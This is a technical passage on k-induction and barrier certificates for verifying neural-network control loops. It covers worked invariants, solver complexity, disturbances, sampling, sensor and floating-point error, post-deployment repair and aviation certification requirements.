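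Chung and Kousik then ran ShardNet controllers from 3,000 starting points for ten steps each. No run violated the safety constraints with the two verified invariants, compared with 0.67% of runs with the unrepaired network. They warn that their repair method scales poorly to more dimensions and may never finish, since fixing one violation can create another.

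## What each extra step of unrolling costs and buys

The inductive step at depth k assumes k good states instead of one, but it requires k copies of the controller network. In a loop without disturbances, the longer assumption has the same effect as a stronger invariant, so we can write down exactly what it adds.

### The invariant behind a k-inductive proof

Let F(s) = f(s, N(s)) be the state one tick after s, and Fʲ(s) the state after j ticks. Let Jₖ be the set of states where the property P holds now and at the next k − 1 ticks:

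Jₖ = all s for which P(s), P(F(s)), …, P(Fᵏ⁻¹(s)) hold.

If P is k-inductive, then Jₖ is an ordinary inductive invariant:

1. Jₖ contains every initial state, because the base case shows that the first k states of every run are good.
2. No tick leaves Jₖ. If s is in Jₖ, then F(s), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(s) are good, and by the inductive step Fᵏ(s) is good as well. Those k good states put F(s) in Jₖ.
3. Jₖ contains no bad state, because P(s) is one of its conditions.

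Conversely, if Jₖ meets these three conditions, the base case and the inductive step both pass. So k-induction on P succeeds exactly when one-step induction on Jₖ does.

For the vehicle approaching the wall, the next position is p + v, so J₂ requires p ≤ 10 and p + v ≤ 10. The network never sets a negative speed, and for v ≥ 0 the second inequality implies the first. J₂ is therefore exactly p + v ≤ 10, the invariant that made k = 1 sufficient.

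The set J₁ is P, and Jₖ₊₁ consists of the states in P that move into Jₖ. *Piecewise Analysis of Probabilistic Programs via k-Induction* (2024) uses a general form of this construction for programs that make random choices, and *The Algebra of Iterative Constructions* (2026) proves that repeating the step never enlarges the set.

The inductive step succeeds at the first k where Jₖ stops shrinking. Jₖ then contains every state from which the loop stays in P forever, so it is the largest invariant inside P. k-induction failed on the property x ≤ 10 for x' = 0.5·x + 0.5·ReLU(3x − 2) because the sets approach the largest invariant, x ≤ 1, without ever reaching it. Increasing k also can't find a smaller invariant such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, because the sets only shrink towards the largest one. According to *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), safety properties of software are often not k-inductive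 for any k.

With disturbances, a state belongs to Jₖ only if every disturbance sequence keeps the next k − 1 states good. If a property is k-inductive, Jₖ is still invariant, but Jₖ can also be invariant when the property is not k-inductive. An unreachable state outside Jₖ may have one run of k good states followed by a violation. That run makes k-induction fail but does not affect a one-step proof with Jₖ.

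### A non-convex invariant from a convex property

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that the inputs producing a given activation pattern (the list of which neurons are on) form a polyhedron, with one inequality per neuron. If the plant is piecewise linear, like the network, then F and all its iterates Fʲ are affine on each of finitely many polyhedra. If P is also a polyhedron, the condition that Fʲ(s) is good becomes a list of linear inequalities on each piece. Jₖ is therefore a finite union of polyhedra and need not be convex.

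Consider a plant x' = 1 + 2u with the network

u = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

The outputs of the two inner neurons add up to |x|, so u is 1 − |x| when |x| is below 1, and 0 otherwise. The system starts at x = −1 or x = 1, and the property is −2 ≤ x ≤ 2. From either starting state, the system moves to x = 1 and stays there, so the property holds.

At k = 1 the inductive step fails because 0 is a good state that moves to 3. A polyhedral invariant cannot exclude 0, which lies between the two starting states. At k = 2 the solver may assume that the next state is good as well, which requires 1 + 2·(1 − |x|) ≤ 2 when |x| is below 1, and therefore |x| ≥ 0.5. This gives

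J₂: −2 ≤ x ≤ −0.5 or 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 2.

Every state in J₂ moves to a value between 1 and 2, which is also in J₂, so the proof succeeds. With the second copy of the network, the engineer needed to supply only the interval from −2 to 2 instead of a union of two polyhedra.

### Why one copy is already hard

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, including many for which researchers have found none after decades of trying.

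Checking is quick once an activation pattern is given, because the network is then affine and the search for an input that breaks the condition is a linear program.

To see why finding a solution is hard, we can turn a logical formula into a network. Give each true-or-false variable an input between 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) is the distance from x to 0.5, so requiring it to be at least 0.5 forces x to be 0 or 1. For the clause "a or not b or c", add the output

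1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c).

The clause's output is 0 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 1 for the other seven. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives 1 for every clause and at least 0.5 for every distance, which a verifier can check. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore be fast on all logical formulas, and nobody has found a method that is fast on all of them.

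This result describes the worst case. It does not say how long a particular controller will take.

### What further copies add

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and k copies have up to 2ᵏⁿ. For ten neurons, one copy allows 1,024 patterns and three copies allow about a billion.

Most of these patterns cannot occur when the state has few variables. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane. With 48 neurons, the lines cut the plane into at most 1,177 regions, so at most 1,177 of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) patterns can occur. Two copies in a loop without disturbances can produce at most 1,177² patterns, or about 1.4 million. Disturbances weaken this argument because each tick adds new free variables.

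Solvers use bounds to avoid trying the patterns one by one, but the bounds can loosen from copy to copy. Suppose that bounding one tick adds an error δ and multiplies any earlier error by L. After k ticks the error is

δ·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With δ = 0.1 and L = 2, the error over five ticks is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.1. With L = 0.5, it stays below 0.2. L depends on the bounding method as well as the plant. For example, the earlier two-neuron controller pulls the state inwards, but bounding the state and the control input separately nearly doubled the width at each tick.

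The inductive step can limit this growth because it assumes that every state before the last one satisfies the property. For the two-neuron controller with the property −3 ≤ s ≤ 3, a tool can cut the range back to ±3 after each tick, so the final range is ±5 for any k. But the last copy then receives the same range as at k = 1, so the extra depth doesn't help.

Deeper unrolling usually helps only if the tool tracks how the variables depend on each other. In the vehicle example, if p₁ lies between 0 and 10, then v₁ lies between 0 and 5, and adding these ranges gives an upper bound of 15 for p₂. Keeping the relation v₁ = 5 − 0.5·p₁ gives the correct bound of 10.

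### Tightening bounds and splitting the state space

Tighter bounds can show, before the main search, that a neuron is always on or always off. Each such neuron halves the number of patterns left to check. In the example with x' = 1 + 2u, the output u is never negative, so x' is at least 1. This fixes all three neurons in the second copy and reduces the patterns from 64 to 8.

Splitting the state space narrows the ranges from the start. In a loop without disturbances, splitting s₀ narrows the input to every unrolled copy, and a tool can check the pieces in parallel. The docking proofs relied on splitting, but the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of state variables.

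Ren and colleagues reduce the work in another way for barrier certificates in continuous time. Their algorithm finds one linear region on the boundary of the invariant set and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the whole boundary. It can ignore the interior because a continuous trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave the set. Under a digital controller, the system's state can jump from deep inside the set to outside it in one tick, so a discrete inductive step has to cover the interior too.

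Network size alone is a poor guide to what current verifiers can handle. The 2026 verification competition included a network with 138 million parameters, while the largest docking query had 480 ReLU neurons. A typical query about an image classifier covers small changes to one picture, where bounds can fix many neurons, whereas an inductive step covers every good state. Nobody seems to have published a test of the same controllers at increasing k on the newest verifiers, so it is unclear how quickly the required computation grows in practice.

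### Barrier certificates that may rise for a few steps

The value of an ordinary barrier certificate is often required never to rise in any step, which is a stricter rule than its purpose needs. *Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems via k-Inductive Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali et al., 2021) relaxed this rule in two ways. Mahathi Anand's later thesis gives the conditions and proofs. *t-Barrier Certificates* had already extended k-induction to continuous time by following the system for a limited time from the barrier.

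In the first version, a function B of the state must meet four conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every initial state.
- B is at least d in every unsafe state, where d > kε.
- B rises by at most ε in one step.
- After k steps, B is no higher than it was at the start.

B is therefore at most 0 at steps 0, k, 2k and so on. In between, it can rise at most k − 1 times, so it never exceeds (k − 1)·ε. Wooding and colleagues use this slightly lower limit instead of kε.

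The second version applies k-induction to the property B ≤ 0, where B is positive in every unsafe state. It closely resembles the definition by Alavi and colleagues.

In the second version, a certificate that works for k also works for k + 1, but in the first it may not. For example, if B alternates between 0 and ε, it returns to its starting value after two steps, so the certificate works for k = 2. If B starts at 0, it is at ε after three steps, so the certificate fails for k = 3.

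Anand gives an example in which the state moves from 1 to 1.5, then to 2 and then to 0, and the unsafe state is 2.75. No linear function works as an ordinary certificate, because a certificate must not increase when x rises from 1.5 to 2 or when x drops from 2 to 0, and the only linear functions that meet both conditions are constant. With k = 3 and ε = 0.5, the function x − 1 satisfies the first version. With k = 2, x − 2 satisfies the second.

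A larger test uses an electrical circuit with current i and voltage v. The current starts between 0 and 0.5 amperes and must stay below 1 ampere. The search covered functions of the form c₁i² + c₂v² + c₃ and found no ordinary certificate. It found a certificate of the first kind at k = 6 in about 20 seconds and one of the second kind at k = 3 in about 15 seconds.

However, one more term makes k = 1 sufficient. With the same circuit values, the function

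i² + 0.1875·i·v + 0.0625·v²

falls by exactly 12.5% at every step. It is at most 0.41 in the initial states and at least 0.85 in the unsafe ones, so subtracting 0.41 gives an ordinary certificate. In this case, extra depth saved a single term.

Alavi and colleagues state more generally that, for any K, a system is safe exactly when a K-inductive certificate exists. For K = 1, B can take a low value on the reachable states and a high value everywhere else. Increasing K therefore never changes whether a certificate exists, but it can allow a simpler one.

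### The price of depth without a network

In *A Scenario Approach for Synthesizing k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*, Murali, Trivedi and Zamani studied the same circuit without using its equations. They sampled 60,000 points, simulated the circuit from each and searched for a certificate with the same three coefficients. The search had no solution for an ordinary certificate but succeeded at k = 6, after about two hours. The guarantee is statistical, with at least 99.97% confidence.

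In a second example, about room temperature, raising k from 0 (which here denotes an ordinary certificate) to 6 increased the solving time from 0.7 to 4.23 seconds. This growth is mild, but the plant is a single linear equation with no neural network.

When a system has random noise, depth can also weaken the guarantee. Anand considers certificates that start at q or below and whose expected value rises by at most c per step and not at all over k steps. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least

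1 − k·q − k·(k − 1)·c/2.

With q = 0.05, c = 0.02 and k = 3, this gives 79%, although the true probability in that example is 99%. With the same q and c, k = 6 would give only 40%. A larger k helps here only if it allows a certificate with much smaller q or c.

### Neural certificates

Wooding and colleagues train a neural network to be a certificate of the first kind. Their three case studies each have two state variables and allow a rise of ε = 0.1 per step:

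- A system with polynomial equations needed k = 3. The certificate network has two hidden neurons, and the solver accepted the seventh candidate.
- A pendulum needed k = 2 and a certificate with 32 hidden neurons.
- A system with exponential and trigonometric terms also used k = 2. Its certificate has four hidden neurons and passed after one round of retraining.

In each case they tested the finished certificate at k = 1 and found a counterexample. They conclude that the k-inductive conditions were necessary, but the test only shows that this function is not an ordinary certificate, which is unsurprising because training had allowed it to rise. A fair comparison would train new certificates at k = 1 with the same effort. They also say that k-inductive certificates generally needed fewer rounds of training, but give no figures.

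### Systems where depth is cheap

Alavi and colleagues avoid repeated copies of the system by studying only monotone plants, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. The runs from the lowest and highest corners of a box of states then enclose every other run from the box, so a tool can simulate a few runs for K steps instead of giving a solver K copies.

In their main case studies, the number of samples is always n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables, so each extra step needs only three more samples. A road with 1,000 segments needed 151,001 samples at K = 50,000, and training took about nine minutes.

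On a road with two segments, increasing the unrolling depth K greatly reduced the number of boxes the method needed. Traffic density starts at 10 or below in each segment and must not exceed 40. At K = 100, the method needed four boxes and a certificate with five hidden neurons, and finished in 0.05 seconds. At K = 1, it had to split the same four boxes into 103,000.

The one-step check fails at the corner where both densities are 40, because the first segment receives more traffic than it can pass on and its density rises to 41.7. The check at K = 100 tests the state reached from that corner a hundred steps later, when the jam has cleared. Unrolling further replaced a very fine division of the state space.

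Only some of these experiments contain a neural controller:

| Study | System | k | Certificate | Neural controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | circuit | 3 and 6 | polynomial | no |
| Murali and colleagues | circuit, from samples | 6 | polynomial | no |
| Wooding and colleagues | three small nonlinear systems | 2 or 3 | neural | no |
| Alavi and colleagues | traffic, 1,000 segments | 50,000 | neural | no |
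| Alavi and colleagues | animal populations, 2,000 variables | 100 | neural | no |
| Alavi and colleagues | protein production, 500 and 1,000 variables | 2,500 and 5,000 | neural | no |
| Alavi and colleagues | oscillators and power networks, up to 13,659 variables | 2 | neural | yes |

The pendulum of Wooding and colleagues does have a controller, but it is a fixed formula.

The oscillator and power-network cases are the most relevant to neural control. The method trains the controller and certificate together, and the largest case took about 13 minutes. Alavi and colleagues report no comparison with K = 1 for these systems, so it is unclear how much the second step helped.

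The controller must also be monotone, meaning it never lowers a control input when a state variable rises. The network that stops the vehicle before the wall violates this condition because it reduces the speed as the position increases. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their experiments cover only systems that are already monotone.

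## Whether a proof about the model certifies the controller

Researchers who say they have certified a controller usually mean that they have proved something about a model of the closed loop. When an aviation authority certifies a controller, it accepts a product for use after weighing evidence about how a company designed, tested and built it. The proof covers a plant rule f, a network N and real-valued states, whereas the product runs in wind, with imperfect sensors and a processor that rounds its results.

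### Disturbances and the margin of an invariant

Adding a disturbance w to the inductive step accounts for errors in the plant model but makes a polyhedral invariant harder to prove. If w can change each state variable by up to d, the proof must show that the undisturbed next state satisfies each face constraint a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ ≤ b with a margin of at least d·(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

The invariant p + v ≤ 10, for the vehicle approaching the wall, has no margin, because when a state has p + v = 10, the next state does too. Suppose that wind can push the vehicle forward by up to 0.1 in each tick. Starting at rest at p = 5, with the maximum push in every tick, the vehicle moves to 5.1, 7.7, 9, 9.65, 9.975 and then 10.1375, which is past the wall. The network never commands a negative speed, so it cannot undo the push. The property is now false, so no other invariant or larger k can prove it.

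A controller that can reverse solves the problem. One example is v' = 0.5·(9.7 − p − v), which two ReLU neurons can compute. If p + v ≤ 9.9, then the next position is at most 9.9 + 0.1 = 10, and p' + v' is at most 0.5·9.9 + 4.85 + 0.1 = 9.9. The invariant p + v ≤ 9.9 therefore holds despite the wind, but in calm air the vehicle now stops 0.3 short of the wall.

Sometimes only the invariant has to change. In the loop x' = 0.5·x + 0.5·ReLU(3x − 2), the range 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is invariant without disturbances, but any upward disturbance at x = 1 takes the state out of it. The range −2/3 ≤ x ≤ 2/3 tolerates disturbances of up to 1/3, because the neuron is off throughout the range and the undisturbed next state lies between −1/3 and 1/3. Both ranges prove the same property in the exact model, so it makes sense to search for the invariant that tolerates the largest disturbances rather than the first one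 that passes.

Of the earlier proofs, Zhou and Tripakis's allowed for an unknown scaling of each movement, while Teuber and colleagues' collision-avoidance proofs held only in level flight. Each proof depends on its stated bound, and only measurements of the real plant can show whether that bound is large enough.

### Between two ticks

A discrete-time proof covers the state only at each tick, but a physical plant keeps moving between ticks. Suppose an object at p = 9.9 moves towards a wall at p = 10 at 2 metres per second, and the controller accelerates it away from the wall at a constant 4 metres per second squared for one second. At the next tick the object is back at 9.9, moving away. Both sampled positions are safe, but halfway through the second the object would have been at 10.4.

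One remedy is to prove a stricter property. If the speed never exceeds V and a tick lasts T seconds, the object is always within V·T/2 of one of its sampled positions. Here that distance is 1 metre, so a proof that every sampled position is at most 9 would be enough. Reachability tools can instead compute every state the plant passes through during a tick, and control-envelope proofs in differential dynamic logic also cover the motion between samples.

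Shorter ticks leave less room for such surprises, but they make the proof harder. To look one second ahead, k-induction needs one copy of the network at 1 Hz (one decision per second) and 100 copies at 100 Hz. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found a similar problem with a method that divides the state space into cells. Their system steers an aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, and its state consists of the distance from the centre line and the heading error. They split this space into 16,384 cells, worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each one, and counted the cells from which it could never leave the runway:

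| Decisions per second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

The analysis gets worse with a faster controller because it rounds the reachable states outwards to whole cells at every tick. In a hundredth of a second the aircraft moves 5 centimetres, while a cell is at least 15 centimetres wide, so the rounding can add far more movement than the aircraft makes. The 0% therefore does not mean that a faster controller is dangerous, and more frequent decisions usually improve control.

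For the continuous case, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error range. This let a reachability tool follow the aircraft for longer without rounding at every decision. The result counts as a proof only if a network verifier confirms that the network's output always stays within the error range. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum could not determine this for about 80% of the cells, even when α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours. Most of the remaining cells passed, but a few had outputs about 5% outside the range. The researchers widened the ranges by 10% and obtained 83%, but most of those ranges remain unproved.

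They also point out that a real controller's timing fluctuates slightly, so it matches neither the fixed-frequency model nor the continuous one. An inductive proof can account for this variation by treating the length of each tick as another free variable within limits. The plant's rule then usually becomes nonlinear, because it multiplies an unknown speed by an unknown time.

### Sensors and cameras

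The formula s' = f(s, N(s)) assumes that the network receives the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) drop this assumption in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They combine the sensor, the software that estimates the state from the sensor's readings, and the controller into one function whose only outside inputs are a disturbance w and an estimation error e. In the simplest version, the network receives s + e, so the next state is f(s, N(s + e), w). An inductive step can use the same formula, with a new e at every tick.

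In the loop with the range ±2/3, the network multiplies a sensor error by up to 3 and the plant halves the result. An error of 0.1 can therefore move the next state by at most 0.15, well within the margin of 1/3. If the network reacted more sharply to its input, a smaller error could exceed the margin. Noisy readings can also make proofs much harder to find, as they did for Bacci and colleagues' cruise controllers.

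When the controller is a neural network, Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to bound the control inputs that the errors could cause in each state. They then assume that any input within those bounds can occur. This covers the worst case but may include inputs that no error would produce. Their analysis also stops at a fixed time, so it does not replace an invariant.

Lin and colleagues note that the error bound can always be made large enough to include every error that occurs in use. It is hard to know how large the bound must be, particularly for a camera. A distance sensor may come with a stated accuracy, but the error of a network that estimates position from images can depend on glare, rain or a missing runway marking. If the bound is large enough to cover all of these, an invariant may not exist.

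The taxiing study replaces the camera with a second neural network, which generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading. Two extra inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent variation in the scene. Chaining this generator to the controller gives one network that takes the state as input, so ordinary closed-loop methods apply. The earlier work behind this model kept the network small by reducing colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16.

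A proof about the combined network covers every image the generator can produce within those limits, but not real photographs that the generator cannot reproduce. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues say that no established method describes all the images a real system might receive. This gap is more serious than a disturbance because a wider margin does not make up for a missing description of the input.

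### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, while the deployed controller rounds after almost every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that attackers can use this difference to make a verifier give wrong results.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. One of their neurons calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In double precision the result is 1, but single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so the result is 0. They used this neuron as a switch inside a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network classified 98.11% of the digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected the switch.

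The order of additions can act as a switch too. Adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ gives 512 in double precision. If 2⁵³ comes first, each added 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0. All eight verifiers missed this switch, though none of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered it. Several of them did trigger an easier version. On one graphics processor, that version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the software processed ten images at a time instead of one.

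These networks were built to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones. The study's certifier, whose code has a machine-checked proof, guarantees that a small change to an image will not alter the network's answer. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the sizes people normally test, 0.14 to 0.3.

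Murray then added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit-reading network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic the two steps almost cancel. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so much of the original signal is lost. The network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and for 24 of these Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false guarantees.

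Murray's remedy is to keep the analysis in real arithmetic and separately calculate how far rounding can move the output. An inductive proof can treat this distance as one more disturbance. As with loose bounds in a one-step check, the rounding errors do not build up from tick to tick. An ordinary controller would probably need only a tiny margin, but an invariant with no margin could still fail.

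The calculation also has to match the hardware. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, such as a fixed precision and order of operations. These assumptions are easier to satisfy on an embedded processor with a single program than on a graphics processor that runs many operations in parallel. Software verifiers can model the exact code but are still too slow for most controller networks. Another option is a network that uses only integers or fixed-point numbers, because its rounding is easier to bound.

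### Changes after deployment

A proof can also stop applying when the plant changes. In the loop x' = 0.5·x + 0.5·ReLU(3x − 2), suppose a worn part makes the plant respond 20% more strongly to the network, so that the second 0.5 becomes 0.6. The state x = 1 now moves to 1.1, so the range from 0 to 1 is no longer invariant. The range from 0 to 0.9 still is, because 0.9 moves to 0.87. If engineers can measure the change, they can rerun the inductive check with the new number, and the old invariant will often pass if it had some margin.

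Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, deal with a different change, in which a new obstacle appears but the plant behaves as before. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and barrier certificate everywhere else. Inside the box they try three repairs, starting with the cheapest:

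1. They recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network. With the other layers and the controller fixed, the conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, so linear programming can solve them.
2. If no weights work, they adjust the controller inside the box as well.
3. If that also fails, they retrain both networks for the box.

A final check ensures that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

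The repair succeeded for all five obstacles in each of four small test problems. Repairs after the first were usually quick. On a pendulum, for instance, the first obstacle took 932 seconds and the next two took 83 and 86. Retraining everything from scratch mostly failed within a two-hour limit. Where retraining succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this average seems to come from only three cases, ranging from about 3.5 to 26 times. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

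A moving system would need another way to stay safe during the fifteen-minute repair, such as stopping. The method also relies on the sensors to find the obstacle. Lv and colleagues assume that the plant's rule is known and unchanged, so their result does not show how to repair a certificate after wear, damage or a change in load.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities demand more evidence when a failure would do more harm. They assign each component an assurance level, from A for the most critical functions down to D for those whose failure would have minor effects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) apply this approach to machine learning. The three work for the aerospace companies Leonardo,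 Airbus and Collins.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only below assurance levels A and B, and only if they learned from labelled examples before deployment. The docking controllers would not qualify, because they learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The collision-avoidance networks imitate a lookup table, so their training might qualify, but a system that prevents collisions would probably need level A or B.

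These limits may loosen. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and automation with no human present, and accepted comments until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described this guidance as a proposal. The paper also listed proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU's AI Act.

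The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its main example is a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA agreed on the evidence needed to show that the network meets the rules, including its operating conditions, training data and test results. The network is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, so it is very different from a network that steers an aircraft by itself.

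A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first version will cover only levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026.

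A closed-loop proof does not provide much of the evidence that EASA asks for. Applicants must show that their training data represent the conditions of use and that the network performs well on new data. They must also show that the network's behaviour does not degrade, for example through rounding, when it is moved to the aircraft's computer. After deployment, EASA expects someone to watch for falling performance and for inputs that drift away from the training data. The FAA's list for a trained model includes its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

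Neither authority appears to accept a formal proof as sufficient by itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that formal methods for neural networks are "being explored" as a way to meet EASA's requirements. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study by EASA and Collins, concludes that such methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some key certification objectives, but it does not recommend any particular tool.

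One good reason for this interest is that conventional software testing measures how much of the code the tests run, which reveals very little about a network because a single input can exercise every neuron. Collins engineers have developed a method, presented by MathWorks, that divides a network's input space into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the error in each region stays below a limit. This directly addresses the authorities' question about new data, at least for networks with few inputs. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu describes the operating conditions as a convex hull, the smallest convex set around given points, because current verifiers can handle that shape. Both methods concern the network's output for a given input, so they don't show what happens over many ticks.

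An inductive proof could be part of a larger safety argument. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues assess an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. They set out the premises on which the system's safety depends. In such an argument, induction could support the claim that the modelled aircraft never leaves its safe region. The limits on wind, timing, sensor error and rounding would be premises, and the applicant would need separate evidence for each.
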